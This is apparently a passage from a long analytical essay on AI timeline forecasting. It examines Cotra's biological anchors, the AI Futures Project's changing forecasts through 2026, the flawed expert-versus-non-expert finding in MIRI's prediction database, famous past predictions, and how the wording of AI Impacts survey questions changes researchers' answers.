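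2. **Convert it into a training requirement.** A child's brain runs for about a billion seconds before adulthood, which gives 10^24 operations. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history together performed perhaps 10^41. Cotra also considered several requirements between these extremes, based on how much data a neural network about as capable as the brain would need.
3. **Weight the possibilities.** She gave 5% to the childhood figure and 10% to the evolutionary one, and most of the rest to the estimates based on neural networks.
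4. **Project what developers can afford.** She extended trends in hardware prices, the efficiency of algorithms and spending on training. The chance of transformative AI by a given year was the share of her distribution that developers could afford by then.

Past chip prices and the computing power used to make existing AI models are measured. The choice of biological comparisons, their weights, and the assumption that spending will keep growing are judgements. Cotra's median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had begun to picture a more specific and somewhat lower bar for transformative AI. Hardware trends could not have given her a reason for this change in her view of what had to be built. By November 2026 she was working at METR, and thezvi quotes her as writing that Anthropic seemed to have already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in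 its safety policy.

### What five orders of magnitude mean in years

Uncertainty about the computing power needed matters less when computing power grows quickly. Suppose a forecaster has narrowed the requirement to a range of five orders of magnitude, with the highest plausible figure 100,000 times the lowest. If the computing power available for training doubles every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law, going from the lowest figure to the highest takes 16.6 doublings, or about 25 years. If it grows fivefold a year, close to the rate Epoch AI has estimated for leading AI models, the same increase takes about 7 years. The full gap between Cotra's childhood and evolutionary figures, 17 orders of magnitude, would take 85 years at the slower rate and 24 at the faster one.

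In the fast case, the forecaster knows no more about what AI requires than in the slow case. The dates are closer together only because computing power passes through the plausible range more quickly. Measured growth can make up for poor judgement in this way, which gives someone forecasting during a boom an advantage over Vinge in 1993.

The calculation assumes that growth continues, which is doubtful at the faster rate. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows about twelvefold in seven years. Developers would have to raise their spending about 8,400-fold to supply the rest, so a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost more than $8 trillion. If fivefold annual growth lasted only four years and then fell to a doubling every 18 months, covering the five orders of magnitude would take 15 years instead of 7. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting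 group behind *AI 2027*, expects growth in computing power and the number of human researchers to slow over time. One of the group's forecasters said that evidence for later dates could therefore leave them less certain, because more of the probability would fall in the slow years.

It also assumes that computing power is the bottleneck. A missing insight could delay human-level AI beyond the top of the range, and better algorithms could move the whole range down. Muehlhauser mentions a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

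### The AI Futures Project's model

The most detailed of the three models comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had placed the automation of AI research in 2027. They later explained that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The two can differ because a distribution with a long tail of late dates can peak well before its median.

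That December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) set out a new method for dating several milestones. One is the automated coder, which the group defines as AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model estimates how much computing power the leading developers will have and how efficiently their software will use it. It combines these estimates into "effective compute", the amount of computing power that today's training methods would need to produce an equally capable AI model. The forecaster then uses METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. In the model, AI takes over more of the coding before that milestone is reached, which speeds up research and makes the software more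 efficient.

| Model | Inputs with measurements behind them | Inputs that rest on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The Uncertain Future | Past improvements in hardware | Computing power needed for AI, and how long hardware will keep improving |
| Biological anchors | Hardware prices and the computing power used by existing AI models | Which biological comparison applies, how to weight the comparisons, and future spending |
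| AI Futures Model | Time horizons, computing power and, since August 2026, revenue | The horizon an automated coder needs, whether growth in the horizon speeds up, and how much automated coding speeds up research |

An input set by judgement can move the forecast date by more than a decade. One such input in the model is whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The argument that doublings get easier is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an unlimited horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. That is a reason to expect growth to speed up eventually, but it doesn't show when. Readers who tried other values of this setting in the online model got dates for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. One who assumed that each doubling would stay equally hard got 2042.

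The structure of the model is also a matter of judgement. The December version put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. Much of the change came about because the forecasters expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. They also adjust the model's results using their own judgement. In April 2025 two versions of the earlier model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Eli Lifland, one of its authors, put his own median at 2030 to allow for the model being wrong or leaving things out.

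### From three years to one

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how forecasters combine measurements with judgement. Three months after the new model appeared, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had published a new version of its time horizon and results for more AI models, which led Kokotajlo to lower his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to lower his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought that an automated coder would need an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person three years. He cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

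We can roughly estimate how far each of Kokotajlo's changes moved the date. In April 2026, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success took a person about 1.5 hours. With 2,000 hours in a working year, a three-year task is 4,000 times as long, or 12 doublings away. That would take 5.5 years at the old doubling time of 5.5 months, and 4 years at the new one of 4 months. Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings and reduces the wait to 3.5 years. The new doubling time brings the date forward by about 18 months, and the new requirement by about 6. The resulting date is late 2029, but Kokotajlo's median is earlier because his model allows growth to speed up.

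No test has shown how long a horizon AI would need before a company preferred it to all of its engineers. Kokotajlo's change of mind has some basis, because if AI is more useful than he expected at its present horizon, a shorter horizon may be enough to replace engineers. But Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to this kind of judgement, and he has never seen an automated coder arrive, so he has had no chance to learn what AI looks like a year or two beforehand. His guess moved the rough date by only six months, which counts in the model's favour. If he had instead announced that Opus 4.6 made him expect automation much sooner, nobody could have separated the effect of METR's data from that of his impression.

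The doubling time also involves judgement, since Kokotajlo and Lifland chose different figures from the same data. Their half-month difference adds up to six months over 12 doublings. Their medians were two years apart, so most of their disagreement must have come from other inputs. The group also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated AI research sooner than the group did. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies thought an automated coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason not to expect one. AI researchers' opinions therefore still have some influence on the forecast, although the model makes them less important.

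Forecasters who use time horizons also have to decide which tasks to measure them on. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. The forecaster had expected it to be only 4 times longer. At four months per doubling, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, the horizon seems to be two or three times shorter than on METR's. In 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* used a different threshold, 80% reliability on month-long tasks. The forecaster thought AI was unlikely to reach it by the start of 2028, and expected full automation of AI research to take more time after that.

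### A forecast that moved to 2027

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two ways of estimating the effective compute that an automated coder needs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes these estimates, which use AI companies' revenue and "uplift", the degree to which AI speeds up coding. Both measures are closer to real work than a benchmark is, but extrapolating them still requires assumptions about the future. The model assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The group set the curve's ceiling above 100% because a ceiling of exactly 100% would mean that people always remain better at some important coding tasks, which it considers unrealistic. The group may well be right, but nobody can confirm this using data on AI that has automated only some of the work.

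The largest change came in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than employ the world's best people without AI. All the forecasters now thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

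| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The November forecast relied heavily on two figures from METR, a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic and an 80% share of the extra speed due to AI. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. If AI accounted for only half of the extra speed, it would make progress 1.45 times as fast.

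The 1.9 figure is based on measurements, but it also depends on judgement. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR got estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would range from a factor of 1.08, which is hardly any acceleration, to about 2.5. The forecasters also had other evidence, but they called METR's report the biggest single influence on their change of mind.

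A year earlier, their dates had been moving the other way. Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November, partly because the group had corrected errors in its model. In November 2026 the group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Forecasts should change when the evidence does, and these forecasters explained their changes in unusual detail. But when a median moves by several years in twelve months, in either direction, the range around it should stay wide.

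Explicit models at least produce intermediate predictions that can be checked against events. The group compared *AI 2027* with what happened in 2025 and judged that events had gone about 65% as fast as in the scenario. That figure combined benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which were fairly close to the scenario, with the speed-up of AI research, which had reached only about 17% of the predicted level. The scenario's later years depend most on that speed-up. METR's study then suggested a much larger speed-up than the group had expected. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo had given acceleration like this only about a 4% chance.

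thezvi agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought that many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster progress for months. He also asked whether the forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph.

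## What past predictions of AI show about expert skill

The AI Futures Project can point to the measurements that changed its forecast dates, which many earlier predictors could not have done. Armstrong and Sotala were surprised by how many had neither broken the problem into parts nor built a model, and some had openly relied on their feelings. If the psychology of expertise is right, such predictions should be poor, and a database of published predictions seemed to confirm this. Some of that evidence still holds after Grace's 2016 correction, but the best-known finding does not.

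### The database

MIRI commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search for published statements about the future of AI. They collected 257 made from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The others described what such a machine would do to society, proposed a way to build one, or argued that building one was impossible.

The 95 predictors had expressed themselves in different ways, so Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year:

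- If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the source reported the views of several experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If the predictor gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, he used that date without adjusting it. The list had about as many of one kind as of the other.

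He read the original passages to decide what people meant by phrases such as "within thirty years". These choices can greatly change a single entry. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later re-analysis, points out that people who say "in about 100 years" and people who say "within about 100 years" probably hold much the same view, but the midpoint rule can put them 50 years apart.

AI Impacts instead recorded the latest year in which each predictor implied that AI was still less likely than not, and the earliest year in which they implied it was more likely than not. The medians were 2033 and 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's rules, so the median doesn't depend much on the method.

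The database also held fewer separate judgements than its size suggested. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results, entries that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added a few predictions that Wang and Potter had missed, which brought the total to 65.

### The published findings

Armstrong and Sotala classified 62 of the 95 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Armstrong and colleagues reported in 2014 that, excluding the seven dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for the experts' dates and 27 years for the non-experts'.

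Whatever year human-level AI arrives, the root-mean-square error of a set of predicted dates can't be smaller than their standard deviation, so the error for the 62 "experts" must be at least 26 years. A little of the spread comes from the predictions being made at different times, but most were made within twenty years of one another. If they had all been made at even intervals over twenty years and had named the same waiting time, the standard deviation would have been only about 6 years.

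According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. In the database, 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. They were more troubled that the number of years between prediction and predicted date had almost the same distribution in both groups.

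The true wait for AI gets a year shorter every year, so predictors who knew something about the date should give shorter waits as time passes. AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait, so later predictors gave slightly longer waits, if anything. But most of the predictions were made so close together, and the predicted waits vary so widely, that the expected fall would be hard to see. Still, all six predictions from before 1980 were for waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

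Armstrong and Sotala then looked at 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. The waiting times in these failed predictions were distributed much like those in the full set of 95, and the two researchers suspected that newer predictors were repeating old mistakes. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 15 were among the 95, so they were partly compared with themselves. The failed group also leaves out longer forecasts, since a 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2040 could not yet have failed by 2012.

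Past predictions give little support to the popular "Maes-Garreau law". Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed that people predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. The law also implies that older people should predict much shorter waits than younger people, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and waiting time (−0.017).

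### The misread column

The error concerned the labels "expert" and "non-expert". Grace pointed out that the published data had no column separating the two groups. The closest column recorded how predictors had arrived at their predicted date, with labels such as "causal model", "philosophical argument", "expert authority" and "unclear".

Sixty-two predictions had the label "expert authority" and 33 had other labels, matching the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Sotala suggested that somebody must have read the label column as a record of who was an expert, and he and Armstrong agreed that the paper's finding rested on an error.

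The label "expert authority" apparently covered both experts who gave a date from intuition alone and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. Experts who used a model or an argument got a different label and were counted as "non-experts". These included the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Brad Darrach were counted as experts. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups, and their "expert" and "non-expert" predictions were similar, as one would expect.

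Grace found about ten entries obviously in the wrong group and another 30 that were doubtful for other reasons. If only the ten were wrong, a large difference between experts and other people should still have been visible, but it might not have been with up to 40 of the 95 entries in doubt. She concluded that the labels were related to expertise, but too loosely for us to learn much about experts from the result.

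Armstrong and Sotala also accidentally showed that dates resting on expert authority looked much like the other dates. Grace thought it was fairly random whether people mentioned their reasons on a given occasion, so this similarity may not mean that explicit models fail to change people's answers. Kurzweil, for example, gave much the same date whether or not he brought up hardware trends.

### The revised breakdown

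Grace did not have time to reclassify all the predictors as experts or non-experts, but AI Impacts had sorted the people in its edited database into four groups. One group was AGI researchers, who work specifically on machines with general abilities, and another was all other AI researchers. Armstrong recalculated the waiting times for these groups. The last column of the table gives AI Impacts' median dates, which cover only predictions made since 2000.

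| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median year, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". His percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which would make the 13% for "others" a single prediction. With groups that small, even a gap as large as the one between 54% for AGI researchers and 27% for other AI researchers would arise by chance about one time in nine.

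The claim that experts and non-experts give the same dates therefore has no support left. In these data the two kinds of AI researcher expected AI decades sooner than the "others" did, although this difference doesn't show which group is more accurate. The finding that predicted dates vary widely still holds, because it doesn't depend on who made the predictions, and so does the evidence against the Maes-Garreau law. The evidence that predictions cluster is now weaker. Armstrong still saw a clear tendency to predict AI in 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", but this window was wider than the one he had used before, and barely a quarter of the ordinary AI researchers fell inside it.

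### Who publishes a date

A database of published predictions leaves out everyone who never published one. AI Impacts identified two ways this could make the recorded dates too early.

According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI, and those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to go into AGI research. Their average predicted date for human-level AI would then be earlier than that of randomly chosen people who had learned as much about AI. AGI researchers are also over-represented among the people making predictions. They made 13 of the 41 predictions since 2000, while other AI researchers, a far larger group, made 16.

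AI Impacts thought the optimism bias was probably no larger than the gaps between the groups' forecasts. These gaps were roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. Another AI Impacts summary (2015) put the first gap at anywhere from about five years to at least sixty. AI Impacts could not rule out that this gap existed because AGI researchers knew something others didn't. If they did, adding twenty years to their dates to correct for optimism would make the forecasts worse.

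The second bias is that people who expect AI sooner have more reason to publish a prediction. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050, with one expecting AI in each decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The other five have no reason to, because AI hasn't arrived yet in their books. The median of the five published predictions would fall in the 2020s, about 25 years earlier than the median for all ten people.

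Surveys allow a rough check because they ask people who might never have volunteered a date. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. AI Impacts estimated the overall difference at about a decade. The difference may have been larger in the early years. All six public predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, while the median answer in Michie's 1972 poll was 50 years. Armstrong and colleagues also noticed the discrepancy and suggested in a footnote that experts who choose to publish may not share the mainstream opinion of their field.

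The joke that AI is always twenty years away may therefore describe people who make public predictions better than it describes AI researchers. Anyone who uses the median published date to estimate the field's opinion should move it later, perhaps by a decade. This adjustment doesn't address whether the field's opinion is accurate.

### Does disagreement show incompetence?

Without the comparison of experts and non-experts, the wide spread of dates is the strongest evidence left in the database. Armstrong and Sotala gave a general argument for taking this spread seriously. We listen to experts because we think their training and experience lead them to the truth. If other experts with the same training reach the opposite conclusion, the training can't be what produced the insight, so we should discount it. We could dismiss a few dissenters as mistaken, but when large numbers of experts disagree,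 an outsider has no special skill at choosing between them. A good track record or a willingness to make testable predictions may help an outsider choose, although judging these is subjective.

Shanteau's list of task characteristics supports the rest of their case, but he rejected this kind of inference. In *Why Do Experts Disagree?* (2000), he used the name "Experts-Should-Converge" for the common assumption that real experts will reach the same conclusion. He argued that experts naturally disagree because real problems are complex, uncertain and still changing while the experts study them. In another chapter, he remarked that decision researchers often seem perplexed by lasting disagreement among experts, although earlier writers had regarded it as necessary.

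Shanteau's position is consistent with his own list, which associates good performance with agreement about the stimuli, meaning the material that experts judge. Two doctors can agree on everything a scan shows and still give different estimates of how long the patient will live.

Experts can even come to disagree by learning from experience. *Experts learn to disagree* models this process and assumes that the feedback people get depends on their choices. Suppose two researchers in 1990 are equally unsure about neural networks. One tries them, gets an encouraging result and learns more every year. The other works on logic-based programs and never finds out what neural networks would have done for her. Ten years later they may disagree sharply about how close human-level AI is, although each has learned real lessons. Neither alone would be a good judge of the date, but each would have information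 that the other lacks.

Averaging experts' dates may give an accurate forecast even when nearly all of the experts are badly wrong, if their mistakes differ. Suppose 62 experts are each typically wrong by 26 years. If their errors are independent, many of them cancel out, and the average of the 62 dates will typically be wrong by 26 divided by the square root of 62, or about 3 years.

But AI researchers read the same papers and use similar methods, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, then *n* experts provide only as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of one third, ten experts are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones. This fits a warning from INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that ten similar experts may provide only as much information as two or three independent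 ones. At the same correlation, 62 experts are equivalent to 2.9 independent ones, and no number of experts is equivalent to more than 3. The average of the 62 dates would then typically be wrong by about 15 years.

We can't tell from the spread of the dates which of these situations we are in, because a mistake that all the experts share moves every date in the same direction and leaves the spread unchanged. So wide disagreement is strong evidence against trusting any one expert's date, but only weak evidence about whether the group's middle date is right. Close agreement wouldn't prove much either, since experts who copy one another also agree.

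How we combine the dates also affects the result. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) examined a large collection of expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that extreme errors were common. Its simulations showed that when errors follow this pattern, the average may never settle, because new extreme forecasts keep moving it. The AI predictions have the same problem. In AI Impacts' version of the database, a few very late dates pull the mean to 2067, thirty years later than the median. The median is much safer here because it stays the same whether the latest predicted date is 2200 or 3000.

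Some of the disagreement in the database may not be real. Armstrong had to put dates for partial AI and superintelligent AI on the same scale, and people who mean different things by "AI" can give different years without contradicting each other. Reducing a forecast to one year also hides how unsure the forecaster was. Two researchers whose medians are 2035 and 2060 disagree much less if both think any year from 2025 to 2090 is quite possible than if each is certain of their date.

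### Three famous predictions

Armstrong and colleagues also studied five well-known predictions one at a time. Two, by the philosopher John Searle and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, concerned what AI systems would be like rather than when they would arrive. The other three bear more directly on whether experts can forecast AI progress.

To avoid hindsight bias, Armstrong and colleagues tried to read the 1955 Dartmouth proposal as an informed reader would have at the time, and they were impressed. The organisers were as expert as anyone could be in a field that didn't exist yet. They understood that a machine could not solve hard problems by trying every possibility, and they had thought about how to build reliable machines from unreliable components.

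Their optimism also had a reasonable basis. Computers could already do complicated mathematics that only highly skilled people had managed before, so it was natural to expect that they would soon cope with ordinary English, which every child learns. Nobody had yet recognised that tasks people find easy are often the hardest for machines, an observation now called Moravec's paradox.

Armstrong and colleagues found two reasons for doubt that a reader could have noticed at the time. Philosophers had been pointing out for centuries how complicated human thought is. And the IBM 701, which one of the organisers had designed, had a memory of 73,728 bits, so expecting intelligence from such machines meant assuming that the brain wastes most of its processing. Armstrong and colleagues thought the proposal would have been close to ideal if the organisers had expressed more uncertainty about which parts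 would be hard.

This case counts against using Shanteau's list to pick out good forecasts, because the organisers had divided the problem well and knew computers from direct experience, but were still wrong by decades. They were less wrong about what was possible than about how long it would take. Machines now use language fluently, which still seemed a long way off in 2014.

In *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for RAND, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, compared AI researchers to alchemists. He described a pattern in which early success led to grand claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he predicted that the optimism of the time would fade in the same way. He argued that human language is full of ambiguity, that people rely on context to resolve it, and that they recognise objects largely unconsciously. Armstrong and colleagues found his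 predictions "astoundingly prescient" and thought he was often right for the right reasons.

He went wrong when he pushed the argument further and suggested that computers might be close to their limit, and that researchers would eventually have to turn to non-digital machines. By 2014 digital computers could beat everyone at chess, win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and translate most texts understandably. Today's language models also run on digital hardware, which strengthens the case against his stronger claim.

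Dreyfus was an outsider, but not a typical layperson. Armstrong and colleagues note that he seemed to know the AI research of his time very well, and he gave detailed reasons that others could test. His example shows that an outsider who studies a field can see a problem its members have missed, but not that the average non-expert's guess is as good as an expert's.

**Kurzweil, 1999.** The test of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 was the most systematic of the three. Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them in random order. Each volunteer rated at least ten, and one rated them all. They could count a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011, since Kurzweil probably chose 2009 for being a round ten years away.

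| Rating | Number of ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not be classified | 58 | 11% |

Excluding unclassifiable ratings, 48% were favourable. A second group of volunteers, recruited through another website, was harsher and rated 57% of the statements false or weakly false, but their test was neither blinded nor randomised. Kurzweil received scores of 94% and 86% in the assessments he commissioned.

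The gap between these scores shows why feedback may not improve a forecaster's methods. Kurzweil had a deadline and a long list of outcomes, far more than most timeline forecasters get. But many of his statements were vague enough for him to count them as successes when the volunteers did not, and he said that even the ones marked wrong "were not all wrong". A forecaster who scores himself this generously has little reason to change his methods. Armstrong and colleagues therefore put more trust in his model, which extends exponential trends in computing, than in his judgement.

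However, nobody in 1999 asked other people which of the same 172 statements would come true, so we can't say how much better Kurzweil did than a well-informed reader of technology magazines would have done. Armstrong and colleagues admitted that it was very difficult to tell, especially in hindsight, how surprising his predictions had been at the time.

### What chosen cases can show

A few famous cases can refute a claim about all experts or all outsiders. The Dartmouth organisers were badly wrong even though they were well qualified and had thought carefully, and Dreyfus, an outsider, was right when experts were wrong. But we can't use these cases to estimate how often either thing happens, because Armstrong and colleagues chose predictions that were already famous, and people tend to remember spectacular failures by experts and correct predictions by outsiders. Few people would quote the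 Dartmouth organisers today if they had written that machine intelligence might take anywhere from twenty to two hundred years.

The same problem affects the conclusion that every predictor examined was overconfident. Confident predictions attract attention, so a sample of famous ones will contain more overconfidence than the field as a whole. There were other reasons to expect overconfidence, though, since psychologists have found it in many groups of people not selected for fame.

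A fair comparison of experts with outsiders would include everyone who made a prediction about AI in a given year, such as 1965, even the critics who are now forgotten because they were wrong. Armstrong and colleagues thought outsiders' predictions were usually wrong, and did not claim that they would prove more accurate than experts' predictions. They thought a reader in 1965 would have had good reasons to reject Dreyfus, but that the computer scientists of the time should still have allowed for the possibility that he was right and watched for the next disappointment.

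## Whether expert surveys give consistent answers

The people in MIRI's database volunteered their dates at different times and in different words. A survey puts the same question to many researchers at once, so we can test whether they give similar dates when the question is worded differently. If they don't, their forecasts are unreliable, regardless of when human-level AI arrives.

### Measuring expertise without right answers

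Many professions require judgments that have no correct answer, such as the score for a film review or the length of a prison sentence. Shanteau and the psychologist David Weiss proposed an index for such cases in 2003. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) explains and tests it. The index is named CWS from the initials of Weiss, Shanteau and the statistician William Cochran, who had earlier suggested a similar ratio.

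CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is how much a judge's answers differ between cases, and inconsistency is how much they differ when the judge sees the same case again. Suppose two doctors rate how ill three patients are on a scale from 1 to 10, and each doctor sees each patient's file twice.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
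| Doctor A | 2, 4 | 5, 5 | 6, 8 | 8 | 1.33 | 6 |
| Doctor B | 1, 5 | 3, 7 | 6, 8 | 8 | 6 | 1.33 |

Both doctors give the patients average ratings of 3, 5 and 7, so they discriminate equally well. The squared distances of these averages from the overall mean of 5 add up to 8. Multiplying by the two ratings per patient and dividing by 2, one less than the number of patients, gives a discrimination of 8 for each doctor. We measure inconsistency by adding up the squared distances of the ratings from each patient's average and dividing by 3, because there are three repeated ratings. The sum is 4 for Doctor A and 18 for Doctor B. Dividing discrimination by inconsistency gives Doctor A a score of 6 and Doctor B a score of 1.33, which is close to what someone rating at random would score in a long test.

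A judge can easily become more consistent by giving every case nearly the same rating, but this lowers discrimination between cases. Doing well on both normally requires noticing real differences between them.

Weiss and colleagues tested the index on tasks with known answers. They had 20 students do mental arithmetic under time pressure, and 12 experienced golfers putt from nine positions. The rank correlation between the index and accuracy was 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf, so the index was informative but often put people in the wrong order. In earlier studies it had separated experts from novices in medicine, auditing and personnel selection. Shanteau's 1992 list of poor performers included personnel selectors, which suggests that a profession can do well on the index without predicting well.

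Weiss and colleagues accept that a good score is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. The astrologer in Larrick and Feiler's example could use a table to give the same forecast for the same birth date every time. Her inconsistency would be close to zero, which would make her score very high even though astrology has no predictive value. Surveys about AI timelines could therefore cast doubt on the respondents' expertise if their answers were inconsistent, but consistent answers would do little to establish it.

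### The AI Impacts surveys

Calculating the index for AI researchers would require asking each of them the same question more than once. AI Impacts instead gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a question to see whether apparently unimportant changes in wording affect the answers, as Grace explains in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

AI Impacts has run the survey four times, inviting people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The 2016 round drew on two venues and had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 round. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) took part. In October 2023, it expanded the survey to six venues and about 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 (15%) took part. For the December 2024 round, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies (10%). AI Impacts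 analysed 1,580 responses after removing people invited by mistake.

Low response rates are normal for surveys of this size, and AI Impacts took steps to limit the bias they can cause. It paid participants, and its 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Some bias probably remains, since people who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than those who studied in North America and were less likely than average to respond. Portfolio adds that the latest sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

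AI Impacts defined human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" means that machines working without human help can do every task better and at lower cost than people. "Full automation of labor" means that machines could be built to do every occupation better and at lower cost than people. For both, AI Impacts asked respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what companies would adopt. The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%.

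| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures up to 2023 come from Sandkühler and colleagues. AI Impacts originally published 2059 as the 2022 survey's forecast for when AI could do every task, and some accounts still use that date.

### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years in which human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It gave the other half a set of years and asked for the probability by each. A researcher with a settled view should give compatible answers to both versions. For example, someone who thinks there is an even chance within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked when the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked for the probability within 20 years.

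In 2023, respondents who were asked for years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The difference went in the same direction in 2016 and 2022, and also appeared for narrower milestones. The published date of 2047 therefore combines two answers 17 years apart.

The effect is also visible in the raw answers, before anyone has fitted curves to them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median responses from 2023:

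| Milestone | Wait until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 2% |

AI researchers gave AI Impacts different estimates of when machines will outperform people at everything, depending on the question. When it asked about every task, researchers asked how long until the chance reached 50% gave a median of 20 years, while those asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 30%. When it asked about every occupation, the median probability within 20 years was 2%.

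### Every task and every occupation

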